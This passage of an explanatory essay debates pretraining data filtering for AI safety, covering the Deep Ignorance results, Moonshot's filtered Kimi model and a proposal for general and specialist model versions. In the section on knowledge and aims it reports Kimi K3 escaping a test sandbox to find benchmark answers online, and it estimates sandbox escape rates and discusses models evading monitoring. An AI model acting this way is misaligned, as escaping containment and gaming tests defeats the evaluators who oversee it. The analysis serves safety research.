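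One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied to Wei in early 2026 with a list of missing details. Wei had not said whether Anthropic used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects, or whether it tested the models with textbook questions or practical tasks. Wei also left unclear whether Anthropic had run the full experiment or extrapolated from simpler ones. Readers should ask Moonshot much the same questions. A report that filtering failed needs as much detail as a report that it worked, because the filter itself may have been poor.

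By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, had moved closer to the sceptics. He wrote that the paper had given too rosy a picture by concentrating on what filtering could do. In his view, it should have stressed that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing documents. The paper's measurements had shown both weaknesses, and O'Brien did not withdraw any of those measurements, but he changed his view of how much the weaknesses matter.

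In 2025 O'Brien thought that attacks using a search tool were a minor worry, because a person could use the same tool without the model. That was reasonable for a chatbot that mostly repeated what it found. He now points to his own work as a counterexample. He knows how to program, yet he gains a great deal from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. A model that does the work, instead of only explaining it, can help even someone who already has all the documents. So a person with a search engine should now be compared with a team of agents that has the same search engine, rather than with a model that only answers questions.

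O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will stop working as models improve, a worry he shares with people who make the first-principles argument. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that stop a model from learning dangerous material later or from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. He considers this a scientific problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. He also thought one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of using the filter for publicity, because headlines reported that it had curbed the model's hacking, while the measured effect was weak. Others in the same discussion doubted that any company treats filtering as a complete solution, and Moonshot's stated aim was more modest than the headlines.

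Both sides accept the main experimental results. They disagree largely about how much of a dangerous task depends on facts the model lacks and how much on skill it keeps. In biology, a missing measurement may stop a capable agent for weeks if it isn't published anywhere the agent can search. In hacking, the agent can read the code and test each idea within seconds, so filtering removes much less of what it needs. Moonshot's small effect is consistent with this, and it is only weak evidence against filters for biology.

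### A filtered model for most people

The researcher who answered Wei also proposed a way to reduce the burden on legitimate users. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions. Most people, perhaps more than 99%, would get a general version that had only ordinary post-training and might know as much biology as a first-year doctoral student. For the second version, the developer would continue pretraining on the removed documents and other sensitive material, and offer it only to people who had registered in advance, such as working biologists.

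An attacker can teach a filtered model the missing subject, which is a weakness of filtering. But the developer can do the same to make a second version that knows the subject, without paying for two complete pretraining runs. EleutherAI's blocklist removed 8.4% of the documents in main pretraining. If those documents are of average length, training the second version on all of them would add less than a tenth to the cost of the run. Modular training also aims to provide versions with and without the knowledge, by keeping it in removable parts, but researchers have tested it only on much smaller models.

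The proposal suits a hosted service better than an open release. The developer can publish the weights of the general version, but it has to keep the specialist version on its own computers and guard it against theft. It also has to decide who qualifies. A university laboratory is easy to verify, while a student, a small company or a researcher in a country with few institutions may find it hard to prove a legitimate need. Even after registering users, the developer would have to monitor what they do with the specialist version, because a vetted biologist can misuse it or lose a password.

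The division would work less well for hacking. Far more than 1% of users write software, and many of them need to find security flaws in their own code. If the general version can't do that, they will all want the version that can.

### Knowledge and aims

A filter limits what a model can do, but it doesn't normally change which results the model's behaviour tends towards when it has a choice of actions. Constantin mentions that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online. A model with less knowledge of hacking might have failed to get out, but it would still tend to look for the answers instead of solving the tasks. It could do that without hacking, for example by reading an answer file that someone had left in the folder.

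For harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it, a rough formula separates the two:

chance of harm = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose a model tries to break out of its sandbox in one run out of 1,000, and its chance of success equals its score on Moonshot's test. In a million runs, the unfiltered twin would escape 905 times and the filtered model 810 times. Training the unfiltered twin to try half as often would cut its escapes to about 450. Scores on real sandboxes would be different, but a filter that leaves most of the skill in place would prevent few escapes. A filter that brought the chance of success close to zero would prevent most of them, even if the model still tried as often.

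A person who misuses a model chooses its goal. If they have the weights, they can train away its refusals, so the model will almost certainly attempt the task and only its chance of success still matters.

Some safety researchers want to filter out training data that discusses in detail how developers test and monitor AI systems, or that reports on past escapes, so that a model working against its developers would know less about how to avoid detection. This would limit the model's abilities in the same way as filtering out biology, and giving the model a search tool would undo the limit just as easily.

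Filtering might also affect a model's aims indirectly. A language model learns to imitate its training text, so a corpus full of stories about AI systems that deceive people could make the model more likely to deceive people too. If so, leaving those stories out would change the model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. O'Brien and others have wanted to test this idea. EleutherAI's distinction between knowledge and propensities is a reason for caution, though, because a model can also learn to deceive from novels, court reports and history books, and nobody can remove all of those from the corpus.
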